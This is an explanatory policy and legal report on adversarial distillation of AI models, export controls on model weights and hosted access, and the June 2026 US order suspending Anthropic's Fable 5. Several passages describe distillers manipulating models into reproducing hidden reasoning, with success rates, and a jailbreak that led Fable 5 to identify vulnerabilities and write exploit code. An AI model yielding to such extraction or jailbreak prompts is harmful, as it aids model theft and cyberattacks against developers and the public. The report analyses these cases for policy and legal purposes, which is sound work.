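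In the same September report, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using Claude to serve Moonshot's own customers. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot passed on nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi users over ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and showed the users Claude's answers. Anthropic said Moonshot did this through 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan, though 金融界 links those accounts to the total of 23 million instead. Anthropic also said that Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

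One of the Kimi users, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had pasted in internal code and working access credentials, which went to Claude. A host can see such sensitive material even when users do not know who the host is.

### How much ability passes to the student

The number of exchanges does not show how good the resulting model is. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has for training. Anthropic likewise says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

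Some of the clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 model in January 2025. It trained several smaller models, built on Qwen and Meta's Llama, on data generated by R1, and published their weights so that outsiders could test them. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and that a model about a twentieth of its size solved 72.6 per cent. The smaller model therefore had most of R1's ability on this kind of task, but it was built on a model that was already good at mathematics. DeepSeek also had an easier job than a competitor sending questions through fake accounts, because it had R1's full reasoning and could query it as often as it liked.

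OpenAI tested how much the reasoning matters and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI trained one version of a base model on a stronger model's exact reasoning and another on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The version trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. This is good evidence that a customer who sees only summaries gets less to distil from, though it doesn't show how close either version came to the stronger model.

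Hiding the reasoning is also only a partial defence. Academic researchers have trained models to reconstruct detailed reasoning from answers and summaries, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved. Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages honest customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for those tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

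OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes distillers who manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. What a text-only customer can obtain therefore depends on the model version as well as the account type.

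The evidence is less clear for the Chinese models themselves. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *The distillation panic* that developers now train models in many stages and use another model's outputs in some of them, which makes it hard to isolate what that model contributed.

The US government has made a much stronger claim. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of the development strategy of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, rather than a supplement to it.

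At least one part of that advisory calls for caution. The agencies list a dozen US models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period ended. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the entries, but readers can't tell from the list how it built the original R1, which came out in January 2025.

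### What the accused companies and China replied

In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a reply from Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team. Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to complete the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days, which Xia suggested would be a Guinness world record.

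This is a strong reply to the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, but a weaker one to the possibility that Moonshot added some of Fable's outputs in the last stage of training, especially if MiniMax could switch to a new model within a day. Still, several researchers noted that the US government had produced no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). OpenAI later linked part of the campaign against its hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence either.

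The companies have mostly said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond about OpenAI's memo. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September accusations.

The Chinese government has said more. In July it insisted that the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). On 9 September, the day after the US agencies published their advisory, the commerce ministry said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports.

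The ministry is right about the technique, and the accusers agree. They object to its use without permission. That complaint is a little awkward for US developers, since authors and media organisations are suing several of them for training models on their work without permission. The developers also compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can rarely check a host's count of exchanges because only the host has the logs. But without the host, outsiders would have no count at all.

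### The bill on distillation

In October 2026, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Harrigan said that the US industry leads by six to twelve months, and that rivals can stay just behind it while spending 5 to 10 per cent as much.

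NIST would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop. That will be difficult because a distiller and an analyst who wants an answer can send the same prompt. The bill covers organisations headquartered in the four countries and those acting under the direction of companies based there. This suits the reported campaigns better than a test based on the user's apparent location, since Moonshot supposedly had accounts in Singapore and Japan. But a host would have to find out who was behind an account before applying the bill's test.

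Harrigan and Whitesides propose guidance rather than a licence requirement or a ban. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass an earlier House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and to sanction the Chinese laboratories involved. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

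### Weights, a substitute or use

In these cases, a person might obtain the weights themselves, a partial substitute for them, or the use of the model. The differences are clearest after the host closes the account. The engineer who copied the file still has the complete model, including abilities she has never tried and that the developer may not know about.

A distiller also ends up with weights that no host can switch off, but they belong to a different model. To the extent that the training worked, that model has the skills the distiller asked the teacher model about. Making it took chips and time, and it may not refuse the requests that the teacher refuses. Closing the distiller's account early leaves them with less training data, whereas closing the engineer's account after 2.2 hours achieves nothing.

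When access ends, an ordinary customer keeps only the answers the model has already given. Those may be harmless, or they may include working malware, in which case the customer no longer needs the model.

One request can serve more than one of these purposes. If Anthropic's account is correct, a question typed into Kimi gave a Chinese user the use of Claude and gave Moonshot another example to train its next model on. Neither received any of Claude's weights. A host can protect the weights by watching the relatively few people who can reach the machines. It has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts to stop someone from training a substitute, and it has to identify each customer before answering if it wants to control use.

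## When access to software or technology is an export

Suppose the model weights are on an American developer's server in Oregon instead of one in Frankfurt, and the engineer in Bengaluru again logs in to find out why the model is slow. A European regulator would first ask who she works for and which records she can open, while an American export lawyer would ask whether anything left the United States and whether the export rules cover it.

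### Export and release

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* first defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. This includes shipping a crate, emailing an attachment, or carrying a laptop in luggage. This part of the definition applies to software in any form, so if the engineer copies a program from Oregon to her own computer, the program has been exported, whether or not she can understand it.

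A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a release to a French engineer who later became a permanent resident of Canada and now works in California on a visa would be treated as an export to Canada.

"Technology" here means only the information someone needs to develop, make, operate or maintain an item, such as a blueprint or a list of furnace settings. Source code is a program as programmers write it, and object code is the version that a computer executes. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, so a foreign engineer in California can use a controlled program without receiving a deemed export, as long as nobody shows her its source code or the technical information behind it.

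BIS treats technology or source code as released when a foreign person's inspection of an item, visual or otherwise, reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. A visitor who walks past a controlled machine with its cover on has not received a release, because the inspection has to reveal technology or source code. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a person could also release technology by applying abroad the knowledge or experience she had acquired in the United States. BIS dropped that wording when it rewrote the definitions in 2016.

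Opening an account does not seem to be a release, because an account that nobody has used reveals nothing. The State Department, which controls exports of military technology under similar definitions, confirmed in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release. The EDPB takes nearly the opposite approach, under which a company has probably made a transfer once it grants access.

### Does using a program reveal it?

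Using a program on a remote server usually does not reveal its source code or teach the user how to write a similar one. For example, someone who uses an engineering program to calculate the load on a bridge sees the answer, but can only guess how the program works.

Remote use of a program can still involve an export. Sending confidential manuals for the program abroad can be an export of technology, and so can sending its output, if the output is itself controlled technology. If a hosted model wrote unpublished instructions for making a controlled chip component, and the host sent them to a customer in another country, the instructions might be an export even though the model never moved. The rules would then apply to that answer rather than to the model, and the host would have to recognise it among millions of others. Published information is outside the rules, so much of what a model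 repeats from its training text would not count.

Weights are harder to classify than programs or manuals. They are not source code, since no programmer wrote them. They might be technology, because nobody can operate the model without them, but the definition of technology was written for information about an item, and weights are more like a part of the item. It is also unclear what revealing them would mean. If it means conveying knowledge, showing someone the weights would rarely count as a release, because a viewer would learn almost nothing from the numbers. But if disclosing the values is enough, showing even a single screenful is a release, though a trivial one.

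BIS has a separate definition of export for encryption software because the US control list covers such software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value. Making controlled encryption software available for transfer outside the United States, for instance on a website that people abroad can reach, counts as an export unless the provider takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. For some products, these precautions include checking the internet address of each system that requests the software and requiring the recipient to acknowledge the export rules.

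On its wording, this definition applies even if nobody downloads the software, as long as it is available "for transfer", meaning that people abroad can obtain a copy. That makes it the closest American rule to the EDPB's treatment of an open account. It looks like a natural model for weights, which also matter for what they do, but it does not cover letting people abroad use software without obtaining a copy.

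### Encrypted files and passwords

Companies often store files abroad or send them through foreign networks. Without an exclusion, each of these movements could be an export of the files' contents. BIS excludes unclassified technology and software if the sender encrypts them end to end to a recognised standard and does not intentionally store them in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. End to end means that the file stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary in one country to the recipient's in another, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The sender and the recipient can be the same person.

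An American developer could keep an encrypted backup of its weights in a data centre in Norway, with the keys in Oregon, without exporting them. BIS does not treat the data centre operator's ability to access the encrypted file as a release or an export. The exclusion for encrypted data is much less useful for a model that customers are using, because the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model in Norway, which means the weights have been sent there in a usable form.

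BIS uses the term "access information" for decryption keys, network access codes, passwords and similar information that lets someone open encrypted technology or software. A person who passes on access information, knowing that this will result in an unauthorised release, needs the same permission as for sending the technology or software itself. The rules also cover using a password to release the technology to oneself. A developer therefore cannot avoid the permission requirement by emailing an encrypted design to an unlicensed recipient and sending the password afterwards.

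In December 2024 BIS added a paragraph on software keys, which let a customer use software or hardware or renew a licence to use it. A key has the same classification as the product it unlocks. Read literally, this might cover the key that a customer's program sends with each request to a hosted model. However, the paragraph also covers renewing existing licences, which suggests that it applies to products customers already have. It does not mention hosted services, and applying it to them would be hard to reconcile with how BIS has treated cloud computing.

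### The cloud opinions

The main American guidance on remote use is in a few letters to companies. In the first, BIS (2009) replied to an unnamed company that had asked whether the export rules applied to renting out computing power. BIS said that providing computational capacity is a service, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends controlled software to the user's computer, that is an export, and providing unpublished manuals or technical advice on how to use the system can be one too.

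The company had also asked whether it exported the results of its customers' calculations. BIS thought it did not, because the customer mainly benefited from taking the data out of the country. The company also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. But BIS reminded it that US persons need a licence for services that they know will directly assist certain missile programmes or the making of chemical or biological weapons. This requirement applies even when the service is not an export.

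The second letter, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (BIS, *Advisory Opinions*, 11 January 2011), is more relevant to the engineer. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains, BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for the foreign IT administrators who looked after its systems. The provider is generally not the exporter of data that its customers store and retrieve.

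This would help a cloud company that hosts another firm's weights and employs foreign administrators. It would not obviously help a developer that runs its own servers, because that developer owns the weights and decides who can reach them. Even a developer that rents from a cloud company may remain responsible. Nixon Peabody (2011), another law firm, objected that the first two opinions covered only a limited range of situations and left the burden of compliance on the cloud user rather than the provider. That places the duty on the party with less information, since a user often cannot tell who administers the machines.

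In 2009 the customers brought their own data and the provider could not see what they ran. A hosted model is different because the host supplies the program. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers a much closer case, an online shop that let people use applications in the cloud, with all their features, instead of downloading them. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back, while the application stays on the server.

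The shop had asked in particular about encryption software that some foreign governments needed a licence to download. BIS answered that those governments could use the software on a server in the United States without a licence. BIS said they could also use software that had been lawfully exported to a server abroad, because that use would not be a reexport. A customer using a language model instead of the shop's application would be in the same position.

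The letter has one awkward reservation, that there "may be export of technology in this context". BIS did not explain which technology it meant. It may have meant instructions for using the software, as in 2009, or results that contained controlled information. Either would fit the distinction between using a program and learning something the rules protect. An engineer abroad who opens controlled design files on a US server is in a different position from the shop's customer, because the files contain technology and their contents are sent to her screen. This is true even if the arrangement is called a cloud service.

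These letters are weaker than regulations. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and its regulations bar anyone from relying on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the rules. Still, the letters were consistent for years, and companies had good reason to build services around them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department departed from the most natural reading of the 2014 letter by requiring a licence for foreigners' use of two hosted models.

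### The one control written for weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, created the only US export control written specifically for model weights. It gave them an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091, which is a code on the list of controlled items. The "E" marks technology, so BIS classified the weights of at least the largest models as technology.

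The entry covered models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more mathematical operations. BIS explained how to count them. For each token of training data, a simple network with *N* weights uses about 2*N* operations to produce a prediction and 4*N* to work out the corrections, so training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND*. A model with a trillion weights that uses all of them for every token reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. BIS admitted that computation was only a proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures.

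Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the moment. A developer could also adapt a published model without falling under the control if the extra training used no more than 25 per cent of the original training operations or 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whichever was higher. Closed models were also exempt if they were no more capable than the best published model, because a thief would have no reason to steal them. The effective threshold would therefore have risen each time someone published a better model.

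Another rule affected distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it. A model distilled from a frontier model could therefore have had the frontier model's training operations counted in its total, even if its own training took little compute. But a competitor could escape the control by publishing the distilled model's weights, as DeepSeek did with its distilled models in the same month.

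A company needed a licence to send weights covered by 4E091 anywhere. BIS would presume against granting one for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 other places, mostly close allies. It reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to all of a model's capabilities. An exception let companies headquartered in the listed places hold weights almost anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries, if the storage facility met certain security conditions. India was not on the list, so BIS would probably have refused a licence to send the Indian support firm a copy.

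The BIS rule exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places, whatever the employee's nationality. An Indian engineer employed by an American developer could have worked with the weights in California without a licence, but an outside contractor might have needed one. The exemption brings export control closer to the EDPB's distinction between George, a company employee, and a separate recipient. But the exemption applied only to deemed exports, so it would not have covered an employee who downloaded the weights in Bengaluru.

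The security conditions included a ban on windows in the core server areas, vetting of anyone with unescorted access, and a programme to detect insider threats. The operator also had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and examine every interface through which someone could reach them "directly or indirectly". For each interface, it had to decide what rate of output the legitimate work required, then monitor the output and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would allow someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

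Copying a trillion weights at one byte each over six months requires about half a megabit per second. A conversation at 100 tokens a second carries at most 1,700 bits a second, so about 300 simultaneous conversations would reach the limit. A popular chat service would far exceed it, but such services already run through a narrow API. The condition would have burdened administrators much more, because their tools are often neither narrow nor slow.

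BIS wrote that it focused on the physical location of weights and of large groups of chips so that people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models through applications and APIs, with no new restrictions. It added that, for approved data centres abroad, API access would become prohibited only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States.

Nobody was penalised under 4E091. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The text nevertheless stayed in the code, and in April 2026 it still included a provision that extended US jurisdiction to weights trained abroad on controlled chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison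 Foerster, describes uncertainty during this period about which parts of the framework remained valid.

BIS formally withdrew the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about rented computing power that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule confirms that the framework had never been enforced. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions it removed, although BIS kept a few of the framework's chip provisions.

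Weights may still be subject to export control after the entry's removal. Items in the United States are generally subject to the rules even when no entry on the list describes them, and unlisted items may still need a licence for an embargoed country or a prohibited use. But information is outside the rules if it is neither software nor "technology" as BIS defines it. The deleted entry was the only one that called weights technology, so it is again unclear whether they are technology, software or neither.

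### Europe, Britain and China

Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, an export includes sending software or technology electronically outside the Union's customs territory, and also making it available electronically to people outside that territory. The exporter is whoever decides to send it or make it available. A company that puts a controlled design on an internal server and gives a firm in Bengaluru access can therefore be an exporter even if it never sends the file.

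The dual-use regulation shares a phrase with the GDPR, but it covers only software and technology subject to EU export controls, and it defines exports by a different border. Norway is inside the European Economic Area but outside the EU's customs territory, so giving a Norwegian firm access can be an export under the dual-use regulation without being a transfer to a third country under the GDPR. The company must also make available the software or technology itself. A customer who types questions into a hosted model does not obviously receive either, though a lawyer could argue that a program is available to anyone who can run it.

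Britain's Export Control Order 2008 defines a "transfer by electronic means" as transmission by fax, telephone, email or any other electronic means. A telephone call counts only if the speaker reads out the relevant part of a document, or describes it so fully that the effect is much the same. It is sensible to judge whether technology has crossed a border without a file by whether the listener ends up with roughly what the document would have given her. By that standard, a customer's ordinary conversation with a model does not transmit its weights. For dual-use items, Great Britain also kept the EU's 2009 regulation after Brexit, and that regulation's definition of an export already included making software or technology available electronically.

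China has most explicitly distinguished remote access from export. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre in Singapore, but not to let users in Singapore query it on a server in Shanghai. The draft would exempt technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

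An engineer who logs in from abroad to administer a model in Shanghai fits neither description well, because she has not deployed the model overseas and an administrator's account gives a different kind of access from a website or app. The final list may settle the point. Until the list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

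The Chinese draft and 4E091 therefore draw much the same line between moving a model and letting foreigners use it. The two governments disagree about much of AI policy, so this similarity is some evidence that the line is practical. The similarity may also reflect a shared commercial interest, since companies in both countries want to sell access to their models abroad.

### Release and "making available"

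The table compares the American rules for controlled technology with the EDPB's test for personal data. The owner is a company in the United States for the American rules and in the EU for the EDPB's test.

| What happens | US export rules | EDPB's transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| A support firm abroad reads a file on the owner's server | Export | Transfer |
| The support firm has an account but has not used it | No release yet, though knowingly passing on a password can need permission | Probably a transfer |
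| An employee opens the file while travelling abroad | Export, unless the encryption exclusion applies | No transfer |
| A foreign colleague reads the file at the home office | Deemed export | No transfer |
| A customer abroad runs a program and sees only the results | No export of the program, according to BIS's 2014 letter | Transfer only if the results contain personal data and the owner discloses them to a separate controller or processor |

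The laws differ in the middle rows because they protect different things. A foreign colleague who has read a controlled design can take that knowledge home, and an export licence lets the government decide beforehand whether that is acceptable. Data protection law relies instead on the employer, which has the same duties whoever its staff are and wherever they travel.

It is harder to decide whether an unused account should count as an export. A rule that applies as soon as the owner grants access suits weights, because an engineer could copy the whole file within hours of her first login, before anybody had applied for a licence. But the rule would also cover many accounts that never cause harm, and requiring a licence for each one is a heavier burden than the standard contract that a data protection authority accepts.

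Borrowing the European phrase would be most misleading for the last row. In common usage, a developer "makes a model available" to its customers without making the weights available to them. In the EDPB's examples, the importer can see the data. Applied to weights in the same sense, the test would cover an engineer who can read the file but not a customer who can only ask the model questions. It is unclear whether it would cover an engineer who can run the model but not read the file. The "release" test gives nearly the same result, though on the ground that the customer learns no source code or weights.

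Neither phrase reliably covers the use of a model, so a government that wants to control use has to say so explicitly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to impose such a control with a letter to a single company.

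## The June 2026 order that treated use of a hosted model as an export

The company was Anthropic, and the letter concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with filters meant to stop dangerous cybersecurity work. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

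### From a jailbreak to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government heard about the researchers' report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials in calls that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A person familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously heard of any national security threat.

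The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes its main sentence. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export the two models, move them between or within foreign countries, or make a deemed export of them. The requirement applied to any destination and any foreign person, wherever located, until further notice. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but gave no reason for requiring one.

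Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, but its wording was broader. If using Fable 5 in Italy was an export to Italy, an American on holiday there also needed a licence. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in California. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that these employees might include the researchers who could fix the problem.

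The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer that night. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new frontier model releases.

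### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, defended the order as a reluctant last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials also said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

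Anthropic disputed this. It reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could check it. The comparison shows that this failure gave an attacker little, but an official could still reasonably have worried that the next one would be more harmful. Anthropic itself thinks that nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

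Some observers suspected another motive. Brian Egan wrote in Just Security that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the June order proof that the designation had been right. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

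### Customers and allies

One of the customers was Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It lost access to the model in the United States as well, although an export licence requirement would not normally affect an American company's use of an American product at home.

The order gave friendly governments no advantage over hostile ones. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders from America's partners, as well as foreign employees of US companies. Those defenders wanted to use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker did. The ban came shortly before a G7 summit in France, which Lutnick attended with President Trump.

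On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order in a second letter. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Mayer Brown adds that he exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners. The approved partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the licence requirement. On the same day another developer released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request and without any known export order.

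The department lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company was still negotiating to bring back Glasswing's international partners, so some allied defenders waited longer for Mythos 5 than the public did for Fable 5.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June tied the withdrawal to three commitments. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick kept the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also publicly promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, share what it learned about jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing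 power for joint research.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The filter applies equally to users in the United States and abroad, and none of the reported commitments depends on a customer's nationality. The department had used a requirement about foreigners to change how Anthropic tests and guards its models for all users.

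### What does a user receive?

Export rules apply to goods, software and technology, and Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown observes that this would be the first time the department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the rules, technology has to be information about some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. A model can produce information about pumps and many other subjects, but that does not make it information for making pumps in the way a pump blueprint is.

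Even if the models were controlled items, a customer would have to receive one for a transfer to occur. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter covered sending or taking the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign nationals. When a customer abroad chats with a model, only the answer leaves the country. The customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so the post argues that calling the exchange a release is a considerable stretch. BIS said in 2016 that even briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it.

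According to the blog post, Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights are different, because their access probably is a release. So the order's legal basis was strongest for the company's foreign engineers, who were also among the first people Lutnick exempted.

Harvard Law Review uses an analogy to object code to counter an argument the department might make, that access to a model is as good as release because customers can distil it. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. If laborious extraction does not turn running a program into a release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model. The distillation argument is also too broad, because it would apply to Anthropic's older models, which stayed on sale throughout, and to a customer who asks a single question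 as much as to one who sends millions.

Treating the model's answers as the export avoids this difficulty, because the customer does receive them. Rozenshtein argues that some answers could be technology under the export rules, for example if they gave someone the information needed to use controlled tools for cyberattacks. But that theory supports requiring a licence for particular answers, and the order also covered recipes and tax advice. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The dispute about Amazon's jailbreak therefore matters legally as well as politically.

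In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the starting point of the government's case from an export lawyer's perspective: the rules have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for treating a model as an item, but a weaker one for treating its use as an export. Software has been controlled for decades, yet BIS's cloud letters generally treated remote use as a service, and they were still on its website when the department lifted the order.

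Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. They argue that BIS would not need the bill if it already had that power. This is weaker evidence than BIS's own letters, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and a 2026 vote in one chamber is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018.

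Harvard Law Review suggests Anthropic could also argue that the rules exclude widely disseminated software. That defence would conflict with the company's best argument, that customers never receive the software, because Anthropic would have to say that hundreds of millions of them had received it.

### Could an end-use power fill the gap?

Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item, even one not on the control list, when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of a risk some factual basis.

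The power is tied to particular countries, however, and the order applied to every country. The department could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer may well use an account registered in Canada, much as distillers have used accounts in Singapore and Japan. That is a sensible reason to look at customers in Canada but a poor reason to require a licence for every Canadian. Lutnick also did not say which military intelligence uses the department had in mind. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

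A more basic problem is that section 744.22(b) applies to the export, reexport or in-country transfer of an item. An end-use power of this kind changes which exports need a licence but does not change what counts as an export, so the department would still have to show that using a hosted model is one. The separate restriction on helping certain weapons programmes, which BIS mentioned to the cloud company in 2009, avoids this problem because it covers services. But it depends on what the provider knows about a customer's purpose, and would hardly have justified cutting off Canada.

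The other authority Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. It allows the government to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, including by informing a person that a licence is required, so a letter was an acceptable form. But the section applies to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. Nobody could have completed that process for two models in three days, so the department would have needed an earlier, broader finding that covered them. This section also controls exports and transfers, so applying it to a hosted model again depends on whether remote access counts as either.

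The department could have used other routes, but these had problems too. Harvard Law Review says that it could in principle have put the models on the control list, but considers this unlikely because the Trump administration had rescinded the entry for weights, 4E091, in May 2025. The entry was in fact still in the regulations, but the department had promised not to enforce it, and it did not cover API access. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary listing under 0Y521, a category that BIS keeps for items it has not yet classified. BIS could then have published technical thresholds for all developers.

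The Treasury's sanctions powers come closer to covering use of a hosted model, since its Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud-based services. But those powers come from a different statute, which bars controls on "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of a private letter that imposes a licence requirement on one company.

### Notice and reasons

Egan notes that the department's private letters about chip sales to China concern particular buyers, and that public rules often follow. The June order used a familiar method, but he called its breadth unprecedented.

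Secrecy and speed can be useful when the danger is a security flaw, because a public notice would alert attackers before anyone had fixed it. But that hardly explains why the government withheld its reasons from Anthropic, which had to fix the flaw. Withholding them also left other developers unsure what standard applied. A company whose model had a similar jailbreak could not tell from the order whether the government would call, send a letter or take no action.

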